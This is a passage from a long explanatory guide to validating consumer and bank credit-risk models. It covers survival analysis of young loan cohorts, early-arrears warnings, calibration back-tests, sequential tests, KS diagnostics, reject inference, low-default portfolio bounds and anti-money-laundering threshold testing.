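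On 30 September 2026, no cohort is complete. If the February, March and April cohorts behave like January's, and 25 borrowers in each cohort repay in full every month, then 340 of the 20,000 loans in the four cohorts have defaulted and 650 have been repaid early. As before, counting only the finished loans gives a default rate of 34%, which is far too high, and counting every unfinished loan as good gives 1.7%, which is far too low.

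A survival model avoids both errors by using each loan for as long as the lender has observed it. For each month of a loan's life, the model estimates the **hazard**, the share of loans open at the start of the month that default during it. *Discrete-Time Survival Modelling with Dynamic Industrial Graphs for Mortgage Credit Risk* (2026) keeps a prepaid loan in the calculation through the month of repayment and then removes it. A young loan also counts up to its current age, and statisticians call it "censored" because its outcome comes after the data ends.

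| Month of the loan's life | Cohorts old enough | Loans open at the start | Defaults in the month | Hazard | Total defaults so far per 5,000 loans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | January to April | | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| 5 | January to April | 19,600 | 160 | 0.82% | 40 |
| 6 | January to March | 14,505 | 90 | 0.62% | 70 |
| 7 | January and February | 9,560 | 60 | 0.63% | 100 |
| 8 | January | 4,725 | 30 | 0.63% | 130 |

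To fill the last column, the lender multiplies each hazard by the number of loans still open in a typical cohort. In month five, that is 0.82% × 4,900, or 40 defaults. *Deriving the term-structure of loan write-off risk under IFRS 9* (2026) describes data of this shape as a triangle, because newer cohorts have fewer months of history. It also points out that survival analysis assumes a loan's departure from the data is unrelated to its risk. That is reasonable for a loan that drops out only because it is new, but not for one that is repaid early, since it can no longer default. The calculation allows for this by counting only loans still open.

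No 2026 loan has reached month nine, so the lender has to make an assumption about defaults in months nine to 12, however sophisticated its model is. Suppose its past cohorts had 100 defaults by month eight and another 100 by month 12. If the 2026 borrowers default at the past rate from month nine, about 229 will default in total, or 4.6%. If their hazard stays 30% higher than in the past, about 259 will, or 5.2%.

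Using 4.2 million mortgages, Yin, Amoaba and colleagues (2026) found in *Drift or Immaturity?* that models trained with unfinished loans counted as good typically predicted default rates 59% to 66% too low for the six youngest yearly cohorts. Correcting for the share of eventual defaults that older loans had shown by the same age cut the error by more than half after 2012, but by only 18% to 42% during the crisis years of 2006 to 2012. On small-business loans, the correction cut the error by 73%.

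Automatic drift detectors can make the problem worse. At the end of September, the January cohort has 130 defaults and the April cohort has 40, so a detector that doesn't adjust for age would report a fall of more than two-thirds. It would be right that the cohorts differ, but they differ only in age. Yin and colleagues prove that more data makes this mistake more likely.

### How well early arrears predict default

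Borrowers who fall behind early are much more likely to default. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Student Loan Borrowers With Early Repayment Troubles* (2021) found that US student loan borrowers with early difficulties were 2.5 times more likely to default. That figure compares two groups of people, so it is a different kind of number from the lender's ratio of 2.5. For mortgages, *Deep Learning for Mortgage Risk* (2016) found that the number of times a borrower had been 30 days late in the past year was the best predictor of further missed payments. *Approaches for modelling the term-structure of default risk under IFRS 9* (2025) reports a 2022 comparison by Breeden and Crook on US mortgages, in which a survival model that used past arrears had the lowest forecast error over both short and long horizons.

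It is harder to show that a cohort with more early arrears will end up with more defaults. dv01, a company that tracks US consumer loans, reported in its *Performance Report* (2026) that troubled loans in the cohorts from the first half of 2025 initially rose at the fastest pace since 2022. But by July 2026, those cohorts were doing better than the last cohort of 2024 had done at the same age. A lender that had multiplied the early figures by a historical ratio would probably have overestimated losses.

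Short-term measures also vary more. *DeRisk* (2023), a study of credit data from August 2020 to July 2021, found that the balance of good and bad borrowers was less stable when the researchers counted missed payments on a single instalment rather than over a year. They thought the short-term measure responded more to the economy and to changes in the lender's own approval model.

A cohort may also default sooner without defaulting more. Yin and colleagues give the example of a cohort that defaults 30% faster than older ones and has been observed for two years of a seven-year period. Multiplying its two-year default rate by the historical ratio of seven-year to two-year defaults would overstate its final rate by 19%. If its true final rate were 10% lower than that of older cohorts, the lender would project one 7% higher.

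In theory, a lender can infer a cohort's speed from the shape of its early curve. In this example, though, the lender would need 58 times as much data to match the precision it would have if it already knew the speed. Adjusting for each cohort's speed produced no significant improvement on any of the four data sets, and a standard hazard model did about as well as the more elaborate method, or better. It makes more sense for the lender to check the month-six measure than to build a more complicated model in May.

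### How the warning goes wrong

The ratio of 2.5 comes from past borrowers on past terms, so the lender needs to notice when either changes. The OCC advises banks to keep a chronology log, a dated list of events such as new marketing, different cut-offs or a new collections strategy. A validator can use the log to check whether a jump in arrears followed one of these events.

Payment relief hides early arrears. If the lender lets 300 January borrowers skip two instalments after a storm, those borrowers can't be 30 days late by month three, and the projection will be too low. The arrears become visible when the relief ends, as happened with US student loans. The lender can avoid this distortion by excluding accounts under relief from both the early rate and the ratio.

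A change in collections practice can also alter the ratio. If staff start phoning borrowers five days after a missed payment instead of 20, many who had forgotten will pay before day 30. The count of late borrowers falls, but a larger share of those who remain will default. The lender can detect this from the roll rate, the share of late borrowers who go on to reach 60 days. At the 43% in the OCC's example, about 45 of the 104 late borrowers would do so. If 65 do, the early count has understated the problem.

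The opposite is common when the mix of borrowers changes. Customers from the price-comparison website may be slow to set up automatic payments, so more of them miss an instalment and then catch up. If only 25 of the 104 reach 60 days, the 5.2% projection is probably too high. The lender should also calculate the measure separately for each sales channel, since the website's customers may need their own ratio.

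New product terms can distort comparisons between cohorts. If the lender moves the first instalment from one month after the loan to two, only one missed instalment can be 30 days late by month three, instead of two. Early arrears will drop sharply in the first cohort with the new terms. The lender can correct for this by counting months from the date of the first instalment.

Early missed payments may also reflect fraud more than credit risk, because someone who borrows under a false identity has no reason to make any payments. Suppose 49 of the 104 late borrowers have never paid anything, compared with the usual 25. The other 55 are the usual number, so the whole increase comes from people who never paid. If the extra 24 are fraudsters, they will all default, but they aren't a sign of more defaults to come. The projection then falls from 260 defaults to 224, a default rate of 4.5%, and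 the lender needs better identity checks more than a new scorecard. To confirm the fraud, investigators can look for shared addresses, phone numbers or bank accounts among the 49.

Finally, staff may hold down the count of early missed payments, especially if their bonuses depend on it. When a bank grants an extension, it moves missed instalments to the end of the loan and shows the account as current. A collections manager who extended 24 loans just before they became 30 days late would cut the count from 104 back to 80, and the warning would disappear. The OCC says banks should generally grant extensions no more than once a year and should track how extended loans perform. A validator can look for extensions that cluster just before day 30 and recalculate arrears from each loan's original payment schedule. The lender should use the recalculated count, which is 104 in this example.

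## Back-testing once outcomes are complete

On 15 February 2027, the lender can compare the January 2026 cohort's predictions with a full year of outcomes. Suppose 255 of the 5,000 borrowers have defaulted, compared with the 200 the scorecard predicted. That is close to the 260 the lender projected from early arrears in May 2026. The lender now has to work out whether the scorecard is at fault and, if so, whether to adjust its predicted rates or rebuild it.

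### Saved predictions and matched outcomes

The lender needs each prediction as it stood on the day of the decision, so for every application it should save the score, the predicted default rate, the inputs, the scorecard version and any override. It can't reliably recreate them later. If it rescored the January borrowers from their 2027 credit files, those who had since missed payments would get worse scores, and the scorecard would look better at predicting defaults than it was.

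The back-test also needs an outcome for every loan. Suppose the lender finds outcomes for only 4,940 of the 5,000 loans because it has moved the other 60 accounts to a collection agency's system. If 40 of those 60 borrowers defaulted, the back-test will show 215 defaults instead of 255, and 215 could easily be due to chance.

The ECB specifies how to count some unclear cases in the tests that IRB banks report to it. A customer who defaults twice in the year counts once. A customer who defaults after being moved to another model still counts as a default for the first model. A payment missed because of a fault in the bank's own systems does not count as a default.

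### Calibration, overall and by band

The standard test of calibration is the binomial test. The lender sets a limit that the actual default rate should exceed only one time in 20 if the prediction is right and loans default independently:

limit = PD + 1.645 × √(PD × (1 − PD) ÷ number of loans)

For 5,000 loans with a PD of 4%, the limit is 4.46%, or 223 defaults. The 255 actual defaults are four standard deviations above the predicted 200. The ECB prescribes a similar test, the Jeffreys test, which uses the actual defaults to estimate the probability that the true default rate is no higher than the PD. For the January cohort, that probability is less than one in 10,000.

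The lender then repeats the test for each band. The table shows two ways in which the 255 defaults might be spread.

| Score band | Predicted defaults | Limit | Actual defaults if risk rose in every band | Actual defaults if risk rose only in band 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (riskiest) | 100 | 116 | 127 | 100 |
| 2 | 50 | 61 | 64 | 50 |
| 3 | 28 | 37 | 36 | 28 |
| 4 | 15 | 21 | 19 | 15 |
| 5 (safest) | 7 | 11 | 9 | 62 |
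| All | 200 | 223 | 255 | 255 |
| AUC | 0.73 | | 0.73 | 0.59 |

In the first case, defaults rose by about 27% in every band, but only bands 1 and 2 exceeded their limits. The other bands have too few defaults for an increase of that size to push them over. A validator would be wrong to conclude that the scorecard had failed only for risky borrowers.

With very large samples, by contrast, a test can fail a model over a small gap. In *Systematic Backtesting of Probability of Default Models with Regulatory Data* (Casellina, Chionsini and colleagues, 2026), a model with a PD of 0.83% and an actual default rate of 0.92% passes with 3,000 borrowers and fails with 50,000. A lender should therefore also work out what a gap costs. With the lender's average loan of $10,000 and a 60% loss on each default, the 55 extra defaults cost about $330,000.

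### Loans that share an economy

The binomial test assumes that one borrower's default says nothing about another's, but the January borrowers all faced the same economy.

The usual way to allow for this is a one-factor model, which also underlies the Basel capital formula. Each borrower's creditworthiness is a weighted sum of a common factor, the state of the economy, and the borrower's own circumstances. A borrower defaults if the sum falls below a threshold. The weight on the economy depends on the correlation, ρ. If y is the state of the economy, measured in standard deviations from normal, the expected default rate is:

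Φ((Φ⁻¹(PD) − √ρ × y) ÷ √(1 − ρ))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. With a PD of 4% and a correlation of 3%, the default rate is 3.8% when the economy is normal, 2.5% when it is one standard deviation better and 5.5% when one standard deviation worse.

The standard deviation of the yearly default rate is then about 1.5 percentage points, compared with 0.28 points for independent loans. The January cohort's 5.1% is 1.1 points above the prediction, and a correct scorecard would produce a rate at least that high about one year in five. The limit rises from 223 to about 342 defaults.

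Casellina and colleagues at the EBA simulated the standard test with a correlation of 5% and a PD of 5%. It rejected 22% to 37% of correct models instead of the intended 5%, and it did worst on the largest portfolios. They then tested the PDs of 45 EU banks on loans to small and medium-sized companies from 2017 to 2024. The standard test classed 16.7% of the exposures as having PDs that were too low. Allowing for correlation between borrowers and from one year to the next reduced that share to about 3%.

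The wider limit makes real faults harder to find. If the scorecard's true long-run default rate were 5.2%, a single cohort would exceed the limit of 342 only about 18% of the time. A bank could also excuse almost any result by choosing a high correlation. At a correlation of 10%, the limit is a 9.7% default rate, so defaults could double and the scorecard would still pass. The lender should set the correlation before it sees the results, based on how much its past cohorts varied.

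Other lenders' results can help distinguish a problem with the scorecard from a change in the economy. If a credit bureau reports that defaults on similar loans rose by about a quarter over the same 12 months, the economy is the likely cause. If those defaults barely changed, the cause is probably the lender's scorecard, customers or collections.

### Rank-ordering and recalibration

The ECB has the bank test whether AUC has fallen since the first validation by dividing the fall by the standard error of the current AUC. With 255 defaults, the lender's standard error is about 0.014, so an AUC that began at 0.73 would have to drop below about 0.71 for the decline to be significant at 95% confidence.

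If risk rose in every band, AUC is unchanged and the lender only has to raise the predicted rates. Multiplying the odds of default (the probability of default divided by the probability of no default) by 1.3 gives rates of 12.6%, 6.4%, 3.6%, 1.9% and 0.9%, which average 5.1%.

Whether to raise them that far depends on how much of the bad year will carry over. In the data used by Casellina and colleagues, the correlation between one year's default rates and the next year's was about 40%, although they consider eight years of data too few for a formal estimate. If the long-run rate really is 4% and the same persistence applies to personal loans, the best forecast for the next year is about 4.5%. The lender might use 4.5% for pricing and keep 4% as the long-run average for capital. If it believes the scorecard was wrong from the start, 5.1% is the better estimate for both.

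If the extra defaults all came from band 5, recalibrating every band by the same factor would lead the lender to overcharge borrowers in bands 1 to 4, where the predictions were right, and still undercharge those in band 5, where 6.2% defaulted. The lender would instead need to find out what the new defaulters have in common and probably rebuild the scorecard.

### Comparing two models on the same loans

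The lender can also score the January borrowers with its previous scorecard, using the inputs it saved at the time. This tests both scorecards on the same borrowers in the same economy, so a bad year can't explain why one did better than the other.

Suppose the old scorecard predicts 240 defaults for the cohort and has an AUC of 0.69. Its total is closer to 255 than the new scorecard's, but the lender should still prefer the new one. The lender can correct the new scorecard's total by raising the predicted rates, but no such adjustment will improve the old one's ranking.

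The comparison favours the old scorecard in one respect, because the lender used the new one to reject the applicants it scored as riskiest. The loans therefore cover a narrower range of the new scorecard's scores, which tends to lower its AUC. The old scorecard's scores are less affected, so a small lead for the old scorecard is weak evidence that the lender should go back to it.

SR 11-7's side-by-side test of adjusted models followed the same logic. If the adjusted version did no better than the original, the Federal Reserve thought the model would probably need further changes or a redesign.

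### False alarms from monthly tests

From February 2027, a new cohort is ready for testing every month. A test at the 5% level gives a false alarm one time in 20. If the scorecard stayed correct all year, 12 independent monthly tests would have a 46% chance (1 − 0.95¹²) of at least one false alarm. Testing five bands separately gives a 23% chance of at least one false alarm in a single month.

The simplest remedy is to divide the 5% significance level by the number of tests. With 12 tests, each is run at about 0.42%, and the limit for independent loans rises from 223 defaults to 237. The lender has to decide in advance how many tests it will run, which is awkward if it plans to keep using the scorecard for as long as it works.

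The monthly tests are not independent either, because the January and February cohorts share 11 months of economic conditions. The lender may see no alarms in a good year and 12 in a row in a bad one, but those 12 are closer to one piece of evidence than to 12. SR 26-2 refers to "persistent deviations" from a bank's thresholds, but the Federal Reserve does not say what counts as persistent.

### Tests that stay valid however often the lender looks

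Sequential tests let a bank check its results as often as it likes, without deciding the number of checks in advance. The bank keeps a running total that starts at 1 and multiplies it by a factor each time new results arrive. It chooses the formula for the factor beforehand so that, if the scorecard is correct, the average factor is at most 1. The total for a correct scorecard can therefore grow only by luck, so a large total is evidence against the scorecard. For example, factors of 1.5, 0.7, 2.5, 3 and 3 would bring the total to 23.6.

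The test raises an alarm when the total reaches 20. By Ville's inequality, a correct scorecard has at most a one in 20 chance of reaching that total, however long the lender keeps monitoring. *On E-Backtesting* (2026) points out that a bank can also stop at any time and report the strength of the evidence so far. For example, a total of 10 corresponds to a 10% significance level. In practice, such tests are often very conservative, so they may miss real faults.

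One possible factor is the probability of the result at a true default rate of 5%, divided by its probability at 4%. If loans were independent, 255 defaults would give a factor of more than 1,300 and trigger the alarm immediately. With a correlation of 3%, the factor is only about 1.36, and the lender would need ten equally bad years in a row to reach 20, assuming each year's economy is independent of the last.

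Overlapping cohorts create a further difficulty. *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (2026) explains that the simple running total loses its guarantee when a forecast covers more than one period. One solution is to keep a separate total for each calendar month's cohorts, so that all the January cohorts share one total. Each total then gains only one factor a year, which makes the test less sensitive, and the correction that keeps the overall false-alarm rate at 5% reduces its sensitivity further.

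*Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (2021) describes another solution, which reduces the total as if every pending outcome will give the smallest possible factor. The lender always has 11 more cohorts waiting, so the reduction could be severe. Sequential tests of the overall default rate are therefore poorly suited to annual outcomes, though they may be useful for forecasts that a bank can check every day.

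### Separating how many from which ones

In bad years it is hard to judge how well a model predicts the number of defaults, but less hard to judge how well it ranks loans by risk. Xu uses this difference in the study of mortgage prepayments, which covers 1.3 million loans from the public data of Freddie Mac, a US mortgage company, with 50,000 from each year from 1999 to 2024. Xu compared a model retrained every January on the previous ten years of data with models left unchanged, and tested each one every month on 20,000 loans.

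Xu starts from an equation that links the actual odds of an event to the predicted odds:

log(actual odds) = α + β × log(predicted odds)

The intercept, α, measures the overall level, and the slope, β, measures how strongly the scores separate likely cases from unlikely ones. If the predictions are perfect, α is 0 and β is 1. When risk rose in every band in the January cohort, α became about 0.26 and β stayed at 1.

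Xu removes α by taking the number of events as given. Suppose there is one borrower from band 1 and one from band 2, and exactly one defaulted. Their predicted odds are 0.111 and 0.053, so the chance that it was the band 1 borrower is 0.111 ÷ (0.111 + 0.053), or 68%. If a recession multiplies both odds by 1.3, the 1.3 cancels and the chance is still 68%. If the slope falls to 0.5, the chance drops to 59%. Xu applies the same reasoning to all the loans in a month at once.

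This also lets Xu test how much AUC moves when the relationship between scores and events doesn't change. For each month, Xu kept the actual loans and the actual number of prepayments, held the slope at 0.759 (its value in 2001 to 2003), and drew at random which loans prepaid. For the retrained model, the variance of the simulated AUCs was 78% of the variance of the real monthly AUCs from 2004 to 2015, the period Xu used to develop the method, and 70% from January 2016 to August 2025, which Xu had held back.

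These estimates are rough, with 95% intervals of 57% to 100% and 48% to 100%. For a model left unchanged since 2015, the simulated variance was 2.7 times the real variance, so the fixed relationship is a benchmark and not a full explanation.

Xu ran a sequential test, with the usual alarm threshold of 20, of whether the slope had fallen below 0.646, which is about 0.1 below the lower end of the original estimate. It raised no alarm after 2016 for either model, while a test of the overall level raised one for both. A lender might want to run both tests because they respond differently to shocks that affect every loan's odds equally. When Xu simulated such shocks, the level test raised an alarm in 64% to 100% of runs, while a related version of the slope test did so in only 5% to 7%.

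The method is slow, however. In simulations where the slope fell from 1 to 0.55 over a year, that related test took a median of 45 months to detect the change. A simpler test that tracks scores took 16, but it gave an alarm in 81% of runs where only the level had changed. Xu had predicted that the new method would detect changes in half the time of its best rival, and reports that it did not. Xu also chose the main version of the slope test after seeing the results, which makes the absence of alarms less convincing.

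A lender that applied Xu's method to 12-month defaults would have nothing to test before February 2027, whereas a mortgage company sees prepayments at once. The method helps the lender interpret outcomes but does not shorten the wait for them.

The method could make better use of outcomes once they arrive. The January and February cohorts contain different borrowers, and an economic shock that raises everyone's odds of default by the same factor does not change the slope. The lender can therefore combine the cohorts' evidence on ranking more safely than their evidence on the default rate. A shock to one group, such as layoffs at a large local employer, could still change the slope.

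### Explaining a fall in the KS statistic

Many lenders measure rank-ordering with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic instead of AUC. To calculate the KS, a lender compares the share of defaulters with the share of good borrowers at or below each score, and takes the largest gap. In the scorecard's predictions, bands 1 and 2 contain 75% of the defaulters and 38.5% of the good borrowers. This gap of 36.5 points is larger than at any other cut-off, so the KS is 36.5%.

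KS can fall even when the scorecard has not changed. If customers from the price-comparison website raise band 1's share of borrowers to 30% and cut band 5's to 10%, and each band still defaults at its predicted rate, KS falls by 10%, to 32.8%.

*A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration* (Wang, 2026) sets out four steps for finding the cause of a fall in KS. Wang, a model validator at Citigroup writing in a personal capacity, has the bank rule out harmless explanations before it attributes the fall to the model.

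1. **Chance.** The bank draws repeated random samples from the old and new loans to put a 95% interval around the change in KS. It looks for a cause only if the whole interval is worse than its threshold, such as a 20% fall. In one of Wang's simulations KS fell by 20.5%, but the interval included smaller falls, so the framework calls only for more frequent monitoring.
2. **Business mix.** The bank sets aside products and channels that appear in only one period, then reweights the old loans so that the remaining products have their current shares.
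3. **Applicant mix.** The bank trains a second model to tell old borrowers from new ones, and uses it to reweight the old borrowers so that their incomes, debts and other inputs resemble those of the new ones.
4. **The model.** If KS is still well below the reweighted benchmark, the bank treats the remainder as deterioration in the model and considers recalibrating or rebuilding it.

In one simulation, Wang raised the share of a high-risk group from 35% to 75%, and KS fell from 51.3% to 21.5%. Reweighting the old borrowers gave a benchmark of 20.7%, so the change in applicants explained the whole fall. In another simulation, Wang weakened the link between scores and outcomes. KS fell from 74.6% to 27.3%, but the benchmark was 75.4%, which correctly indicated that the fall came from the model.

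Wang tested the framework only on simulated data, and one result suggests that the third step needs care. In the second simulation, old and new borrowers had identical characteristics, so the model used to tell them apart should have had an AUC near 0.5. Its AUC was 0.644, perhaps because it had fitted random noise. Real data have many more variables, which makes it easier to fit noise.

The fourth step also needs an adjustment. Recalibrating every borrower's odds by the same factor can correct odds that are too high or too low overall, but it leaves the borrowers' order unchanged, so it cannot restore KS. Fixing a genuine fall in KS requires new variables, different weights or separate scorecards for different groups.

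Most of this lender's investigations would probably end at the first step. With 200 to 255 defaults in each cohort, the interval around a change in KS extends about 20 percentage points in each direction. KS would have to fall by roughly 40% in a single cohort before the lender could confirm a fall of more than 20%. Pooling 12 cohorts and comparing them with an equally large reference sample would shrink the margin to about six points, but the lender could not do this until January 2028.

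## Models whose outcomes are rare or never seen

By February 2027 the lender can back-test the loans it granted in January 2026, but waiting longer won't show whether the applicants it rejected that month would have repaid. Waiting also doesn't help a bank whose borrowers almost never default, or one that reports suspected money laundering and seldom hears what the police found. A bank that models a run on its deposits may not see one for decades.

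### Guessing how rejected applicants would have repaid

Suppose the lender grants 5,000 loans a month and rejects 3,000 applicants. If 8% of the rejected applicants would have defaulted, the lender may be turning away profitable customers. If 25% would have defaulted, the cut-off is working as intended. The 255 defaults among the January borrowers are consistent with either rate.

LendingClub's public records show how large this gap can be. *Hidden Tails* (2026) covers 390,644 applications from 2012. LendingClub approved 53,367 of them, and 8,644 of those loans defaulted. It rejected the other 337,277. Without any assumption about the rejected applicants, the default rate among all applicants could be anywhere from 2.2%, if no rejected applicant would have defaulted, to 88.6%, if all of them would have.

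Lenders use **reject inference** to estimate how rejected applicants would have behaved, then add the estimates to the data. *Deep Generative Models for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) describes augmentation as a simple approach, in which the lender gives more weight to the accepted borrowers who most resemble the rejected applicants. If it approved one in four applicants with a certain profile, each of those borrowers counts four times. This works only if the rejected applicants with that profile would have repaid at the same rate as the approved ones. They might not have, because a loan officer may have rejected them for a good reason that isn't in the data.

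In another method, parcelling, the lender assumes that rejected applicants default at some multiple of the rate for accepted borrowers with similar scores. If the accepted borrowers default at 10%, a multiple of 1.5 gives 15% and a multiple of 2 gives 20%. The lender can't tell from the accepted loans which multiple is right. Heckman's two-stage model estimates the lender's decision and the borrower's default together, but it needs assumptions about how the two are related.

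Outcomes are "missing not at random" when the chance of seeing an outcome depends on the outcome itself, even among people with the same recorded details. *An Overview on the Landscape of R Packages for Credit Scoring* (2020) treats this as the most relevant case for lenders. Reject inference then depends entirely on expert judgement that nobody can test.

Collecting more accepted loans does not make up for the missing outcomes of rejected applicants. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) shows a similar problem with users' ratings of chatbot conversations. When the sampling was slightly biased, a larger sample did not remove the bias, and the 95% error bars contained the true value much less than 95% of the time. Similarly, a lender with 60,000 loans a year can measure its borrowers' default rate very precisely and still know little about its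 applicants as a whole.

One possible solution would be a "shadow variable", a detail about applicants that predicts default but had no influence of its own on the lender's decision. Bücker (2026), in *The price of a weak shadow variable*, looked for one in 9,780 applications to a German bank. The bank had accepted 4,000 of them, and 169 of those defaulted. An earlier analysis that Bücker co-wrote had used the number of months at the current address because it barely affected acceptance, but Bücker found that it barely predicted default either. Of the 13 details on file, only the credit bureau score predicted default strongly enough, but the bank had relied on it heavily when deciding.

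That is to be expected, because a competent lender bases its decisions on whatever predicts default. Bücker found no usable variable in LendingClub's 1.8 million applications from 2014 either. LendingClub had a minimum credit score that year, and 66% of the applicants it declined scored below its lowest-scoring borrower. It therefore had no borrowers with similar scores whose repayment could show how those applicants would have repaid.

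Reject inference can still improve a scorecard somewhat. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (2024) tested a method on simulated applicants, whose outcomes were all known. The method recovered between 22% and 36% of the performance lost by training a scorecard only on accepted applicants instead of on everyone. The simulation was a favourable case, because selection depended only on recorded details.

Rejected applicants' repayment records on other loans are better evidence. *How Costly is Noise?* (2021) followed the credit reports of both approved and rejected applicants. More than 90% of all applicants had at least one loan product on their report, and the rejected ones had higher default rates across products. A lender that buys this data learns about real repayments, but only for people whom some other lender accepted. A default on a $500 credit card is also weak evidence of how someone would repay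 a $10,000 personal loan.

### Approving a small random share

The lender can replace the assumptions with evidence by approving some of the applicants it would otherwise reject, chosen at random. If it approves 60 of the 3,000 each month, it will have made 720 such loans after a year. Suppose 108 of them default. The default rate is 15%, and the 95% margin is:

1.96 × √(0.15 × 0.85 ÷ 720) = 2.6 percentage points

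So between about 12.4% and 17.6% of all the rejected applicants would have defaulted. The lender can infer this without knowing why it rejected anyone, because each approved applicant represents 50 others and the lender chose at random which of them got a loan.

If the programme starts in January 2027, the evidence will not be complete until the end of December 2028, when the last of the 720 loans finishes its 12 months.

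At a loss of $6,000 each, the 108 defaults cost $648,000. If the 612 good loans earn $700 each after costs, they bring in about $428,000, so the programme loses about $220,000. On the same figures, a group of loans breaks even at a default rate of about 10.4%. Even the bottom of the range is higher than that, so the lender was right to reject these applicants as a group.

The lender may still have set the cut-off slightly too high. If it divides the 720 loans into three equal groups by score, it might find that the 240 just below the cut-off default at 9%. The margin of error for that group is 3.6 points either way, so the lender can't yet tell whether lending to such applicants would be profitable. To find out, it would have to run the programme for longer or take more of its sample from that range.

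Concentrating on applicants near the cut-off also saves money. *Adaptive Bounded Exploration and Intermediate Actions for Data Debiasing* (2025) proposes limiting both how far below the cut-off a lender approves applicants and how often it does so. The lender then learns nothing about applicants below its lower limit. That is sensible if it would never lend to them, but it could not use the results to estimate the default rate of everyone it rejects.

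*Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) uses 59,593 applications from Kreditech, a German firm that made very small loans. Kreditech accepted 39,579, rejected 18,047 and granted the remaining 1,967 without scoring them. The unscored loans made it possible to test reject inference on people a scorecard would normally have turned away, and such a test is cheap when loans are small.

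Random approval raises questions of fairness because two applicants with identical details may get different answers, and nothing about them justifies the difference. A computer should make the draw so that staff can't steer approvals toward people they like. A draw that ignores race, sex and age, which Regulation B covers, doesn't itself discriminate on those grounds.

The harm to borrowers is harder to dismiss. In the example, 108 people would have a default on their credit record from a loan that the lender expected many of them to struggle to repay. To limit the harm, the lender can offer smaller loans and exclude applicants who clearly can't afford the instalments, but it must then limit its conclusions to the people who remained in the draw.

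However, rejection can perpetuate old mistakes. If a bank's staff used to turn down most applicants from one neighbourhood, the bank has few loans there, and a new scorecard trained on its loans will be least reliable for people who live there. Random approvals give such applicants a chance to show, by repaying, that the scorecard is wrong. But 720 loans are too few to measure small groups precisely. For a group that makes up a tenth of the rejected applicants, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points either way.

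### Portfolios with few defaults

By contrast, a bank that lends to 500 large banks observes every outcome, but hardly any are defaults. If it estimates an annual PD of 0.05%, it should expect one default every four years on average. If the true PD were ten times higher, the bank would still see no defaults in about 8% of years, so one year without defaults is weak evidence that its estimate is right.

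The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision doesn't bar portfolios with few or no defaults from the IRB approach in its guidelines. A bank can pool its data with other banks' or combine neighbouring rating grades, such as AAA, AA and A. It can also convert a default rate over several years to a yearly figure. Governments often rescue failing banks before they default, and in such cases the lender can treat the lowest rating short of default as a stand-in for default when it ranks borrowers. It must then adjust the resulting probabilities of default to match the actual definition of default.

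Where back-testing can't give strong evidence, the Committee lets a bank rely on a review of how it developed the model, process verification, and benchmarking against agency ratings, bond spreads or share prices. But rating agencies and investors can misjudge the same borrowers as the bank.

If the PD itself is too unreliable, the Committee lets the bank put an upper bound into the capital formula instead. Pluto and Tasche (2005), in *Estimating Probabilities of Default for Low Default Portfolios*, provide a widely used way to calculate one. If borrowers default independently with probability p, the chance that none of n borrowers defaults is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the highest p at which that chance is still at least 5%:

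upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With no defaults among 500 borrowers, the bound is 0.60%. With none over 1,500 borrower-years, such as the same 500 borrowers followed for three years, it is 0.20%.

The bound is the highest PD that the data don't rule out, so it will usually be well above the true PD. It also depends heavily on the confidence level. For 500 borrowers, it is 0.14% at 50% confidence and 0.92% at 99%. Pluto and Tasche thought levels below 95% more appropriate. *Bayesian estimation of probabilities of default for low default portfolios* (Tasche, 2011) reports that banks and supervisors often discuss which level to use.

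Tasche proposes avoiding the choice of a confidence level by using a Bayesian estimate, which starts from an assumption about which PDs are plausible and updates it with the data. If the bank starts by treating every PD from 0 to 100% as equally likely, the average PD after observing 500 borrowers without a default is 1 ÷ 502, or 0.20%. The bank then has to defend the starting assumption instead of a confidence level.

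When a bank has several rating grades, Pluto and Tasche use the "most prudent estimation principle". Suppose the bank has 100 borrowers in grade A, 400 in B and 300 in C, and none defaults. A's PD can't be higher than B's or C's, so the worst case for A is that all three are equal. The bank can therefore use all 800 borrowers to calculate the bound for A. It uses 700 for B and 300 for C. The 95% upper bounds are 0.37% for A, 0.43% for B and 0.99% for C. The method assumes the grades are in the right order, so a bank can't use it to test its rank-ordering.

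The independence assumption is doubtful for large banks, which lend to one another and suffer in the same crises. A year without defaults may only show that conditions were good that year. Pluto and Tasche therefore repeated the calculation with the one-factor model and a correlation of 12%, the lowest value in the Basel formula for companies at the time.

| Borrowers with no defaults | 95% upper bound, independent | 95% upper bound, correlation of 12% |
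|---|---|---|
| 700 over one year | 0.43% | 1.45% |
| 300 over one year | 0.99% | 2.78% |
| 300 over five years | 0.20% | 0.37% |

The last row also covers 1,500 borrower-years, but correlation makes its bound nearly twice as high. That bound assumes that one year's economy has only a modest influence on the next. If bad years tend to come in runs, five clean years are weaker evidence and the bound should be higher.

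Banks sometimes complain that the method is too conservative once a few defaults occur. With three defaults among the same 800 borrowers, the observed default rate is 0.375%, but the bounds for the three grades are 0.97%, 1.10% and 1.57%, even if defaults are assumed to be independent. Pluto and Tasche suggest scaling down the grades' estimates so that their average across the portfolio matches the observed rate or, to keep some caution, an upper bound on that rate.

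### Money-laundering alerts

Banks use monitoring systems to flag payments that might be money laundering. An investigator reviews each alert and decides whether to file a suspicious activity report with the authorities. The bank seldom learns whether the customer committed a crime. It can count how many alerts lead to reports, but that measures how often its own investigators agree with the alerts. It knows even less about the payments that raised no alert, because nobody reviewed them.

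In the *Interagency Statement on Model Risk Management for Bank Systems* (2021), the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC accepted that banks might have to test these models differently because of "the lack of information about realized outcomes". They also recognised that most such models put coverage ahead of efficiency, so a bank might accept more false alerts to miss fewer real cases. Prudent banks would still periodically test whether their filters and thresholds were effective, and have the system independently validated.

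The agencies didn't specify how to test a threshold, but the usual method is to sample cases that score below it. Suppose a system scores each month's customer activity from 0 to 100 and raises an alert at 70. In one month it raises 1,000 alerts, and investigators file reports on 100 of them. Another 20,000 customers score between 50 and 69. The bank picks 400 of these at random, and its investigators conclude that 4 deserve a report. That 1% rate implies about 200 missed cases among the 20,000, twice as many as the system found.

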